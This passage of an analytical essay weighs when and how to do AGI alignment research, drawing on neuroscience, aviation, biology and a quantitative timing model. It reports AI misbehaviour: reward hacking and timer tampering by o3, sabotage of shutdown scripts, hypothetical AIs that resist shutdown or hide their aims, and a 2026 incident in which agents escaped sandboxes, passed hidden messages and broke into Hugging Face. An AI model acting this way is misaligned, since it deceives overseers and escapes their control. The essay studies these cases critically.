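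Byrnes argues that an AI could resist shutdown even if nobody gave it that motive on purpose, contrary to a view he attributes to Hawkins, Yann LeCun and Steven Pinker. His example is curiosity, which sounds harmless. A curious AI might reason that people could fail to keep it supplied with new and interesting things, and so have a reason to get control of its own situation, perhaps by sweet-talking its owners. Many different goals give an AI the same reasons to seek power and stay switched on, which researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes accepts that some motives would be safe, but he says nobody knows how to give an AGI exactly those motives.

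LeCun thinks he does have a method. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposes a planning machine with a hard-wired module that measures the machine's discomfort, much as pain and hunger do in animals. That is close to a steering subsystem, so he and Byrnes agree that an AI needs one but disagree about whether anyone knows what to put in it. Byrnes thinks LeCun's plan would fail, and he asks anyone with a method to write it as pseudocode so that others can work out what it would do. The request is fair, though Byrnes can't yet meet it himself.

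Pinker and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell are more inclined to think that powerful AI won't arrive until people have solved the problem of motives, or that nobody would want to run an AI that didn't care about people. Byrnes replies that such an AI could still make its owners a lot of money, just as slaves made money for masters they hated while waiting for a chance to revolt.

George could also say that the answer will become obvious once people know more about how AGI learns. Byrnes considers this a reasonable guess but strongly believes it is wrong. He expects research on the details of the cortical algorithm to give basically no help with alignment, since the innate drives are elsewhere in the brain. (George's view that people can adapt as problems arise is a separate argument, about timing.)

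### What would a wiring map of the brain reveal?

If the two subsystems need separate research, a funder has to work out which tools help with each. Byrnes tried this in 2023 for connectomics, the mapping of connections between neurons in a brain, and concluded that people should speed it up.

Byrnes draws an analogy with machine learning. A training rule produces the vast set of numbers in a trained neural network. Someone who copied all the numbers would have the results of the training but only indirect evidence about the rule. He thinks a wiring map of the cortex would be like the copied numbers. In the hypothalamus and brainstem, though, genes lay down hundreds of peculiar circuits that each do a specific job, so a map would show much of what he wants to know. Researchers have also neglected these circuits, except where a disease gave them a reason to study them, as obesity did for hunger.

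Better maps might also help with whole brain emulation, which means running a working copy of someone's brain on a computer. Byrnes likes the idea because people would roughly know what they were getting. He doubts that it will come first, since anyone who understood the brain well enough to emulate it could already build a brain-like AGI. But if complete maps of human brains already existed by then, the two might arrive at nearly the same time.

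Most readers of the post accepted this reasoning, and one wanted similar analyses of many other technologies. The most useful objection came from a software engineer in the Princeton laboratory that led the first whole-brain wiring map of an adult fruit fly. He agreed that maps would be most interesting outside the cortex but disputed the timetable. Byrnes had written that it was not crazy to hope for whole primate brains in the 2020s and whole human brains in the 2030s. The engineer thought even a mouse brain would take roughly a decade, and he called that estimate somewhat optimistic because people still had to proofread the software's tracing of the neurons. Byrnes replied that he had only meant it wasn't impossible, and that he was counting on new techniques, such as one that labels each neuron with its own barcode so that software can follow it from slice to slice.

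If the engineer is right, connectomics may be good for safety in principle but still come too late, since a map finished in 2045 can't help anyone design the drives of an AGI built in 2035.

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist who commented on a draft of Byrnes's post, makes a related case in an Asterisk essay, calling for brain-mapping megaprojects and suggesting comparisons of the steering circuits of related species that have different social instincts. He cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if most of the brain's detailed evolved instructions were in those regions and the cortex relied on learning.

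More recent experiments support Byrnes's view of where social drives come from. In 2025 Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that help turn isolation into an unpleasant state similar to loneliness, which makes the animal seek company. David Anderson's laboratory at Caltech found a circuit in the same region that helps control when mice mate. Both laboratories found these circuits without a wiring map of the whole mouse brain, so the lack of one can't be the only thing holding the field back. These findings are still far from explaining how to build a machine that wants people to do well.

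The other half of Byrnes's prediction, that maps would reveal little about how the cortex learns, looks less secure. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with some 500 million connections, and recordings of what tens of thousands of its neurons respond to. The researchers found that neurons with similar responses tend to connect to each other. As Byrnes would expect, this mostly describes the result of learning. But any proposed learning rule now has to produce that pattern, which narrows the search. He may still be right that connectomics helps more with the drives, but "only slightly helpful" seems too low an estimate for the cortex.

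A wiring map also leaves a gap on the steering side, because it doesn't show which chemical messengers each neuron releases or can detect, and the hypothalamus depends heavily on these messengers. Byrnes would like to have wiring and messenger data together. Scientists have had the wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* for decades and still can't emulate the animal faithfully.

### Can the two subsystems be studied separately?

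Human social drives respond to things that the steering subsystem can't represent. Marblestone gives the example of feeling ashamed after making a mistake in front of a scientist he admires. His brainstem can't represent the concept of a scientist. His learning subsystem learned that concept from scratch, so his genes couldn't specify in advance which neurons would represent it.

Byrnes's solution is a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal from activity in the learning subsystem. Laughter is one of his best-developed examples. He thinks circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is otherwise safe, as in tickling. A Thought Assessor learns which thoughts tend to come before that signal. Over the years it learns more abstract ones, until an adult laughs at a joke about an awkward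 dinner. The instinct stays simple but comes to respond to ideas that genes could not specify.

If that is how social drives work, researchers can't fully understand them by studying the steering subsystem alone. Byrnes predicts that the Thought Assessors are in the learning subsystem, mostly in and around the striatum. Songbirds' innate drive to copy a song also depends on learning. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons respond to how closely each note matches the memory, so its brain can't calculate the reward without that memory.

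A reader of *Two subsystems* raised a smaller version of this problem when he asked whether curiosity might arise from how the learning areas are organised rather than from the brainstem. Byrnes replied that when a connection runs between the two, attributing the result to one side is a bit arbitrary. This is sensible, but it means the border between the learning areas and the brainstem depends partly on where one chooses to draw it.

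His order of research is still defensible. He could say that people already know roughly how a brain-like learner works and that a rough idea is enough to study the drives. But these points count against his stronger claim that cortical research would give basically no help with alignment. Someone who wants to design a Thought Assessor for friendliness will need to know how the learner represents friends.

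### Would knowledge of the drives also make AI more capable?

Marblestone divides modern AI into three ingredients: architectures, learning rules and training signals. He thinks AI researchers have substantially mastered the first two, while the signals that drive learning remain "deeply underexplored". He offers this as a reason to study the steering subsystem for the sake of alignment, but it is also a reason to expect a large capability spillover. If the missing ingredient of human-like learning is a better set of rewards, then researchers who work out the brain's rewards will also have found what AI needs to learn like a human.

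Some drives that make people social also help them learn. Marblestone describes a 2012 model by Ullman, Harari and Dorfman of how an infant might learn to follow someone's gaze. The infant starts with two built-in detectors, one for faces and one for an object making another object move. Things that move other things are usually hands, so the infant learns to recognise hands. The face detector draws its attention to eyes, and since people tend to look at what their hands are doing, the infant learns to tell where they are looking. It can then learn by watching and imitating others. Mechanisms like these would be useful to a company that wanted an AI to learn quickly from people, whether or not it cared about making the AI kind.

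Byrnes's table partly allows for this, since its first row lists drives that any AGI would need. He suspects that these are easy to find, because there is already a lot of work on curiosity in machine learning, a program that detects human speech is trivial to build, and a competent researcher might find a good enough set of drives after a couple of tries. If so, neuroscientists who describe these drives would give developers little help, because developers would have found them anyway. But Byrnes also says that finding them might be super hard, and in that case research on steering could supply the part that was holding AGI back. A cautious funder might therefore support work on sympathy and guilt before work on how infants learn to attend to speech, though a map of the hypothalamus would cover both.

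The Astera Institute, a non-profit, is about to test how well the two kinds of research work together. Byrnes works there, and in February 2026 Astera hired George to lead its AGI research, with more than $1 billion committed over the coming decade. Jed McCaleb, Astera's co-founder, announces in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* (2026) that the aim is to speed up "safe, efficient and aligned AGI". He expects brain-inspired systems to be "more naturally aligned with how humans think and perceive".

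Byrnes's argument applies directly to that sentence, since a sociopath thinks and perceives much as other people do. The announcement lists problems for George's team such as adapting continually, organising memory, and working out which action earned a reward when rewards are rare. These concern how a system learns from rewards, and none concerns which rewards would make it care for anyone. McCaleb also promises open science, so outsiders could use whatever the team finds. Astera may well do good work on motives too, since it employs Byrnes, but an institute that had adopted his order of research would have put the larger team on the drives.

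### What if AGI comes from language models?

In his reply to George, Byrnes explicitly assumes that AGI won't involve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and that people will invent it without much help from them. He doesn't argue for this assumption there because George shares it. He believes many alignment researchers give this scenario more than a 10% chance, which he considers enough to justify thinking it through.

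He has become more careful in describing the limits of language models. He used to say they would plateau, but in a later note to *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he calls the word "a poor choice born of sloppy thinking". In a February 2026 interview, he compared them to chess engines, which keep getting better at chess. He still thinks language models will never match a human brain in some abilities, especially in new territory with no human examples to learn from, but he conceded that their present abilities would probably have surprised him. In *Can you expand your argument why LLM will not reach AGI?* he writes that he is "not that confident", and that he doesn't want to draw people away from preparing for the possibility that language models do reach AGI. His guess is that superintelligent brain-like AGI is between 5 and 25 years away, though he says it could come sooner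 or later than that.

The assumption matters because language models learn how to behave in a different way. They learn first by imitating an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up human knowledge and human ways of behaving together. A reader asked Byrnes whether developers already know how to make AGI helpful and docile, given that today's models mostly are. Byrnes said today's models were irrelevant because brain-like AGI would be too different. That is consistent, but the same difference means his order of research has little to offer if language models do become AGI. Marblestone says much the same about the whole two-part model of the brain.

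The next kind of AI might also mix new methods with existing ones. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues that even a new paradigm would probably share a lot with language models, such as neural networks and deep learning. One of Byrnes's readers suggested using a trained language model as the learner and adding a steering subsystem that points to concepts the model already has. The designers could then reward something like "helping people" without first discovering how the brain finds that concept. Byrnes has sketched a version of this, which he calls a plan for "mediocre" alignment. This approach would require much less neuroscience.

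These doubts weaken some of his advice more than the rest. Very few people study how the brain produces kindness, so even a 10% chance of brain-like AGI could justify funding more of them. Asking George to stop is harder to defend at that probability, because in most cases where someone builds AGI, his stopping would have achieved nothing.

Byrnes's assumption also leaves out a case in which his argument would be quite strong. Another reader pointed out that a clunky language model might be barely good enough to invent a better kind of AI within a year or two. That successor could be a brain-like planner that doesn't imitate people as the language model did. Its makers would then have a year or two to learn how to write its drives, unless somebody had already worked that out or the language model could do it too.

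## Can control be worked out before the system exists?

Many engineers doubt that anyone can design an AGI's drives, or any other means of controlling it, before there is an AGI to test. In *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, Byrnes grants that the argument for waiting has a "giant kernel of truth", because a lot of safety work will depend on details of a design that nobody has yet, and the work will be easier when researchers can run tests on real code. But he doesn't think this is a reason to put off the work that people can already do.

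### The case for learning by building

LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has compared AI to jet engines. He told the BBC, according to TechSpot, that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. The EA Forum post *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety* quotes another version of the comparison, in which he predicts that AI will become safe by "iterative refinement", as cars and aeroplanes did, and that getting it slightly wrong may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

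In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun compares making AI safe to making turbojets safe. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he says, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise, and airliners needed decades of fine-tuning. He argues that engineers can't start the equivalent work for superintelligent AI because they don't have a good design for it. He also thinks that people who fear switching on a superintelligence and immediately losing control are imagining something no sensible engineer would do, like putting a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without a test flight.

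George seems to hold a similar view. Byrnes says George suggested more than once in his interview with Faggella that AI will develop gradually, so people will notice problems and adapt.

OpenAI has turned this idea into a policy. It wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) that it used to picture AGI arriving in a sudden jump, in which case developers could only practise for it by treating weak systems with more caution than those systems needed. OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and thinks the way to make each one safe is to learn from the one before. It also argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that gradual release gives governments and the public time to adjust while the stakes are fairly low.

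Even someone who distrusts AI companies has good reason to take this seriously. A researcher trying to make AGI safe in 1985 might well have studied programs made of hand-written logical rules, the leading kind of AI at the time. Very little of that work would help with a language model.

OpenAI also earns money by releasing models, so the argument serves its interests. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023) compares the company's plan to an oil company's statement on climate change. A self-interested argument can still be correct, but the self-interest is a reason to check how OpenAI describes its own history. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the 2025 post but objected to what it says about the language model GPT-2. The post attributes OpenAI's decision to hold GPT-2 back at first to the old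 view that progress would come in a sudden jump. But that release was already gradual as well as cautious, since OpenAI released the model in four sizes over nine months of 2019 and published what it learned along the way.

### How jets became safe

LeCun is right that nobody in 1930 could have listed the faults that engineers later had to fix in turbojets. His dates are slightly off, because Frank Whittle filed his turbojet patent in January 1930, but Whittle didn't run an engine until 1937.

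One of the worst failures was in the aircraft rather than the engine. The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers in 1952. Two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean in early 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators raised wreckage from the sea and tested another Comet's fuselage in a water tank, raising and lowering the pressure inside until the metal split. The cause was metal fatigue. The makers had tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and it had lasted many times longer than the aircraft that crashed. But they had already used the same section for a high-pressure strength test, which inadvertently made the metal more resistant to cracking.

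So careful people ran a sensible test and got the wrong answer, and they found the right one only after passengers had died. This supports LeCun's claim that engineers learn from working machines, but it also shows how much that learning depended on the circumstances. The failure was impossible to miss, airlines could ground the fleet, the wreckage held the evidence, and a fault in a Comet could kill only the people in it or underneath it. TIME's editors added a note to LeCun's interview that trial and error in aviation killed thousands of people.

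The disagreement is mostly about that last condition. If the worst mistake with AI is about as bad as an air crash, people can learn as they go. LeCun assumes it is, and nobody can tell from the history of jets whether he is right.

### Why start early?

In a 2014 passage that Nielsen quotes, the computer scientist Stuart Russell makes a different comparison. He considers alignment with human values an intrinsic part of AI, as containment is of nuclear fusion research. He rejects regulation of basic research as infeasible and misdirected, and proposes instead that the field change its goals and aim for intelligence that is provably aligned with human values.

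In the main kind of fusion reactor, the fuel is hotter than 100 million degrees, and magnets keep it away from the walls. If the fuel touches the walls, it cools and the reaction stops. Fusion physicists couldn't get power without containment, so they never had to choose between working on one and working on the other.

Russell and LeCun disagree less than they seem to, because both would make safety part of the design. LeCun wants to hard-wire guardrails into the system so that it can't produce an output that breaks them. He thinks writing the guardrails is a bit like writing laws for people and not as hard as others claim.

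But the fusion comparison is incomplete, because a badly aligned AI can still make money, while a reactor that can't contain its fuel produces no electricity to sell. Russell expected the need for alignment to appear early, because even fairly unintelligent systems have to work among people. He was partly right, since companies have a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as a chatbot insulting them, but they may have little reason to fix other faults.

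One of Byrnes's three reasons for starting now is that several kinds of AGI are possible, and researchers are already choosing between them, mostly according to what will get them a job or a good publication. If one kind is much harder to control, people need some hint of this before they spend decades building a system they can test.

Another reason to start early is that nobody knows how long the research will take. If it takes fifteen years and people start when AGI is five years away, they will finish ten years after AGI arrives. Having a system to experiment on would help, but it might not be enough. Byrnes points out that cancer researchers have plenty of patients to study and cancer is still a hard problem.

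His remaining reason is that people are slow to agree, even when the argument is good. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, but most geologists accepted this only in the 1960s. Suppose that, a year before builders finish a system, someone proves that its design can't be made safe. The builders will have staked their careers on it and are unlikely to drop it in time.

Of these points, I find the one about choosing between designs the most convincing reply to LeCun, because a rough idea of which designs are dangerous doesn't require the details he says are missing. But this point is hard to act on. Byrnes has some early ideas about what to speed up, though his main advice is to speed up research into that question.

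### Would people see the danger coming?

George's hope that people will adapt depends on AI causing noticeable problems before it causes terrible ones. Byrnes doubts that it will. People planning a coup usually wait until they expect to win rather than starting with a feeble attempt. A capable AI with bad aims could likewise be docile and helpful as long as that served its aims, so the danger could grow every year while complaints stayed flat or fell.

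He also thinks a new kind of AI could get most of the way to AGI without attracting much attention. Until it clearly outperforms language models, hardly anyone outside its research community has a reason to look. He guesses that the time between the world noticing and the system becoming catastrophically dangerous might be a couple of years, and could plausibly be zero. Progress could be too fast for governments to react, even though George is right that it won't be infinitely fast.

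The coup argument shows that people might get no warning, which is bad enough, but it doesn't show that they should expect none. An AI can't wait for the right moment until it is good at planning and hiding its aims. Its weaker predecessors may act too early and fail in plain view, as many coup plotters have.

Byrnes worries that even if warnings do come, people will solve each small problem narrowly and then treat the fact that it was small as a sign that AI is safe. He compares this to early 2020, when pundits mocked fears of COVID by pointing out that it had killed fewer people than flu, even though cases were growing exponentially.

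### Gliders and weakened bacteria

Some inventors, such as Wilbur and Orville Wright, have learned control from experiments without first building the dangerous version. Wilbur told a meeting of engineers in 1901 that wings and engines were already fairly good, and that balance and steering were the main unsolved problem. The brothers had tested a way of twisting the wings on a kite in 1899, and they flew gliders near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, each year from 1900 to 1902.

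The Wright brothers learned things from their gliders that they could not have guessed. The 1901 glider produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated, so they built a wind tunnel and measured some 200 small wing shapes. In 1902 their new glider sometimes slid sideways into the sand during a turn. They solved the problem by making its fixed tail movable, and flew hundreds of glides that autumn. They added an engine the next year and flew on 17 December 1903. Nine days earlier, Samuel Langley's aircraft, which had a much stronger engine but a far less developed steering system, had fallen into the Potomac River.

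Unlike Fermi's team, the Wrights could study control separately from power, because a glider is an aircraft without an engine. Their history supports putting safety first about as well as any history could, but it also supports LeCun's view, since they learned nearly everything by building and flying. The gliders they built first happened to be unlikely to kill them. But glider tests couldn't reveal dangers that came from the propellers, one of which broke in flight in 1908 and caused a crash that killed Orville's passenger.

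Biologists faced a harder case in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether this could create a new disease. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments, such as giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or inserting DNA from tumour viruses. In February 1975, well over a hundred scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under containment that matched the estimated risk, but that the most dangerous experiments should stay on hold.

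Part of the containment was physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air. A cleverer method was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Roy Curtiss's group in Alabama bred a strain that needed chemicals rarely found outside the lab, and bile salts killed it. This took much longer than people at Asilomar had expected. Later experiments suggested the danger was smaller than people had feared. When researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, for example, it was far less infectious than the virus itself. The US government began to relax its rules within a few years.

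The biologists didn't know how dangerous their work was when they agreed on the rules, but they knew enough to contain it. They then used the contained experiments to learn how dangerous it was. This seems a better model for AI than waiting for a full theory or building first.

AI developers have rough equivalents of both methods. A small model is a bit like a glider. But a glider steers in much the same way as a powered aircraft, whereas a weak AI might behave well only because it is weak. The equivalent of feeble bacteria is a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to contain an AI. But a capable AI can look for a way out, which Curtiss's bacteria couldn't do.

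### What AI researchers predicted

AI has its own record of early predictions. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that if people use a machine they can't easily interrupt, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Researchers now call it *reward hacking* when an AI earns its reward in a way its designers didn't intend. In a well-known example from 2016, a program playing a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets instead of finishing the race.

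By 2025 this was happening in serious work. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that OpenAI's model o3 cheated in about 30% of its attempts at one set of research-engineering tasks. When o3 had to make a program run faster, it sometimes tampered with the timer. METR asked the model ten times whether the user would have wanted this, and the answer was no each time.

Resistance to shutdown was also predicted before it was observed. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that even a robot designed only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't play chess when it is off. In 2025 Palisade Research gave language models some simple maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. Several models sabotaged the script so that they could finish, and some did so even when instructed not to interfere.

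Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that the instructions were ambiguous. When they told the models plainly that shutdown mattered more than finishing the task, the models they tested complied. So the experiment is weak evidence that these models care about their own survival. But the result is still fairly close to what Omohundro predicted. His robot didn't care about survival either. It resisted shutdown so it could keep playing chess, and the models seem to have resisted so they could finish their maths problems.

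Both men reasoned from very general facts about goals, long before there was a system to test, and both were roughly right, so people can learn something about control in advance. But their predictions were about what would go wrong and offered little help in preventing it. Wiener also liked to compare machines to the monkey's paw in the horror story, which grants wishes literally. Today's models usually understand what people mean, as o3's ten answers suggest, but sometimes do something else anyway.

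Methods of prevention have mostly come from working systems. In its 2025 post, OpenAI gives the examples of AI-written critiques, which helped people notice flaws in other AI output, and of using the model o1's ability to reason to improve its own alignment. Another method is chain-of-thought monitoring, in which one system reads the reasoning a model writes before it acts and looks for signs of trouble. Omohundro could hardly have designed this in 2008, since he had no reason to expect that AI systems would reason in readable English.

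Even so, people don't automatically learn how a system works by building it. OpenAI's chief scientist attributes progress in AI mainly to increasing computing power, under the heading "Intellect we don't fully understand". Fermi had to understand his pile to make it work at all, but AI developers can make a model more capable by making it bigger, so if they want to understand it they have to study it separately. OpenAI warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones.

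### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other AI developers. OpenAI was testing how well the agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on their own, could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them in sandboxes and left off some of its product safeguards to measure their full ability. Many of the sandboxes had no internet access, but agents could use a shared store of software packages.

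The incident is a good test of whether people notice problems and adapt, because signs of trouble had been appearing for two months. The dates below come from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and its shorter companion, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Began leaving notes for one another in the package store | – |
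| 26 May | Got onto the internet through the store | Around this time, one team saw agents using the notes and the internet |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the store | Investigated an alert, and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | Took it offline, cancelled passwords and closed the known routes |
| 7–8 July | Found a new way onto the internet and rebuilt the message board | Restarted the tests on 7 July |
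| 10–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | – |
| 19–20 July | Took control of an internal research cluster | Followed up an alert and traced the break-in to its own agents |

Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some passwords and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

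The agents were mostly trying to pass the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already found the expected answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they got it. They spent days attacking Hugging Face in search of a better solution. In fact, OpenAI's version of the scoring program made no such check, so they gained nothing from the attacks.

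METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, investigated the agents' behaviour independently and published a 91-page analysis on the same day as OpenAI's report. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), the analysis focuses on how the agents worked together through the message board to carry out the attack. OpenAI had asked the two organisations to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, so the evidence for the warnings in May and June, which matter most here, is OpenAI's own account. That account is easier to believe because it is fairly damning to OpenAI.

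At the end of July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models might not have thought of this as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The reasoning OpenAI published in August is less reassuring. One agent noted that attacking an outside company with leaked passwords was "arguably unauthorized", then went back to thinking about its goal. Another hesitated for the same reason until a fellow agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

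### Did OpenAI adapt?

In some ways the incident went as LeCun and George would predict. The agents obtained some private data, but nobody died, and OpenAI says its customers were unaffected. Engineers found the cause within days of the alert on 19 July and published a long account of it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It locked away the main model involved, delayed some large training runs, tightened its sandboxes and put much more computing power into monitoring agents' reasoning.

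The earlier response is the main problem for their view. People at OpenAI had known about reward hacking for a decade, and in late May one team saw agents using the notes and the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In June the staff on call understood that the agents were using the package store as a message board, but let the test continue. The leaders who handled the failure in July didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They unknowingly wiped it when they repaired the store, and the agents had a new one two days later.

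They had adapted as if the problem were one of security. They closed the routes the agents had used but did not address the agents' habit of looking for routes, which is very close to the narrow fix that Byrnes warned about. When OpenAI (2026) first admitted its part in the break-in, on 21 July, it still described it as a "security incident". A month later it listed four kinds of misaligned behaviour that had contributed.

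The delay may also have made the agents worse. The main model was still in training while the first message board was running, and OpenAI found that both forbidden communication and probing for weaknesses became more common during a training run that contributed to that model. The training then rewarded some of this behaviour. An AI that gets away with something in training can learn to do it again, whereas cracks in one Comet did not make the next Comet more likely to crack.

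This case was also easier than the one Byrnes fears. The agents weren't waiting for the right moment to act, and they left their messages in a shared store and wrote their plans in English. People still took more than two months to work out what was happening. I don't see why the same people would do better against an AI that was trying to hide.

Gradual release would not have helped either, because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The danger came during a safety test, before the public could have learned from using the model. OpenAI now writes that its safeguards have to stay ahead of its models' abilities, and that it should slow the growth of those abilities when necessary. This is much closer to the safety-first order than its 2025 position, which stressed learning from systems already in use.

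Some of what OpenAI learned could only have come from working agents. I doubt anyone would have guessed that the agents would hide messages in folder names. But OpenAI also reports that the guardrails in its own products would have flagged the attack as unsafe, so it had a useful safeguard and hadn't switched it on. It could also have written a rule before the first run that a test should stop if the agents got out of their sandboxes. The staff on call in June would then have known what to do.

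## How should safety research be spread over time?

Even if researchers can work out some of the means of control in advance, they have to decide which safety work to do now and which to leave for later. A rule for stopping a runaway test would have helped OpenAI's staff in June 2026, but it would have been little use in 2014, when OpenAI didn't exist and nobody knew what its agents would be like. Other safety work is far more useful if people do it long before they need it.

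### Ord's case for leaving technical work until later

The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014) that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. He imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that a different part of the problem mattered more, that policy would have achieved more, or that ordinary AI researchers were going to do her work anyway. She couldn't have known this at the start, but she would have wasted less effort if she had waited.

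Some kinds of work are more valuable when done early. The sooner someone notices that a field is heading in the wrong direction, the more the field benefits. Skills, political influence and well-run organisations stay useful for years. Increasing the resources available for later work can matter even more. Money invested in the stock market might buy twice as much labour two or three decades later, and Ord thinks an early hour spent recruiting people could well produce a hundred hours of later work.

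Ord also gives a reason for doing some technical research early. Research may have stages that must be done in order, like the floors of a skyscraper, so adding people at the end couldn't make up for a late start. He is least certain about this reason, since the examples he knew from business ran for a couple of years at most. Byrnes raises the same kind of concern when he worries that alignment could take fifteen years, and if Byrnes is right, Ord gave this reason too little weight.

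Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 could easily have had less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction could have had ten times as much. If both guesses are right, an hour spent on growth or direction in 2014 could have been worth a hundred times as much as an hour spent on specific research. He had no data for either figure. He concluded that people should spend the following decade mostly on direction, skills and growth, and the decades after that on the technical problems.

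That decade ended in 2024. Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave an even chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, so specialist technical work is now due even on his own schedule. If AGI comes before 2040, his plan has a weakness, because investments in growth take time to produce results. People who are unsure how much time they have should invest less in growth.

Ord allows early technical work if it shows whether a risk is real, earns academic respect for the field, or keeps a movement going. These exceptions are sensible but so broad that almost any early paper could qualify. Byrnes's best reason for starting now is that people are already choosing between kinds of AGI. This fits Ord's scheme quite well, because it is about setting a direction.

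### A model of the final stretch

Ord suggested that quantitative models might improve on his essay. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, offers one for a much shorter period in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). The period runs from when an AI can do all of software engineering to when AI beats the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task. Gan models a single laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, in shares i, x and s that add up to 1.

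- **Computing power** is K = K₀e^(Gt), where t is the number of months since the start, K₀ is the initial amount and G is the growth rate. It doubles every six months.
- **Capability**, F, rises from 0 to 1 at the rate dF/dt = φ(F)(xK)^ε. The factor φ(F) shows how much a model of capability F helps with research, and it grows tenfold over the period. The exponent ε is ½, so four times the computing power makes research twice as fast.
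- **Safety knowledge**, S, grows at the rate dS/dt = aσy(s), where σ is the knowledge gained in a month at the usual safety share of 5%. The multiplier y(s) = ½ + ½√(s/0.05) equals 1 at that share and 2.74 if safety research gets everything. The productivity a is the great unknown, and it equals 1 if Gan's estimate of σ is right.
- **Danger** is λ = (h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt)e^(−S), the monthly rate at which people permanently lose control of AI. The state risk, h(F), comes from running a model of capability F, and the step risk, k(F), comes from each advance to a stronger one.
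- **The chance of catastrophe** is P = 1 − e^(−H), where H is λ added up over the whole period.

Adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later model. Slowing down can therefore help because, although the laboratory is exposed to each model for more months, it also has more months to learn.

Most of the numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI and has proposed ways to slow it. In its worked example, the period lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group thinks strict outside checks would lower this to 40%, and that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a twelve-month pause at the start. From this he calculates that σ is 0.086, so a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. He assumes half the computing power normally goes to capability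 research and 45% to customers.

These are judgments, and nobody has measured any of them. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers in which the median estimates of the risk are 5 to 10%. But starting from a lower risk doesn't change his main result, because he scales down his limit on danger to match.

### Why two promises need a minimum productivity

A government might promise that the monthly danger will never exceed a ceiling. To keep rivals from taking the lead, it might also promise that safety work will never delay AI by more than a year. Gan shows that the government can't safely make both promises unless it knows that the productivity of safety research meets a certain minimum.

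He sets the ceiling at 0.0492 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. If nobody had done any safety research, the final model's state risk would be 2.82 a month, a rate at which people would lose control after about eleven days on average.

1. The danger has to fall by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, which is about 57. Since ln 57 is about 4.05, the laboratory needs 4.05 units of safety knowledge.
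2. If all its computing power goes to safety research, it gains 0.086 × 2.74, or 0.236 units a month.
3. It therefore needs at least 4.05/0.236, or 17.2 months.
4. It has 30 months, made up of the normal 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay.

Seventeen months fit into thirty only if a is at least 17.2/30, or 0.57. If safety research is half as productive as Gan supposes, the laboratory cannot keep all of the promises. If productivity could be close to zero, the laboratory cannot safely promise any ceiling below 2.82.

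The laboratory also has to build the system, so 0.57 isn't enough. Gan proposes spending a year only on safety research, then following the original capability schedule a year late. By then the computing power has quadrupled, so capability research needs an eighth of it instead of half. If safety research gets the other seven eighths, the laboratory ends up with about 6.8 units of knowledge at the expected productivity. It needs 4.74, because advancing at full speed adds as much danger as the model's state risk and so requires one more halving. The plan therefore works if a is at least 4.74/6.8, or about 0.69. Nobody knows whether a better plan would work for values of a between 0.57 and 0.69.

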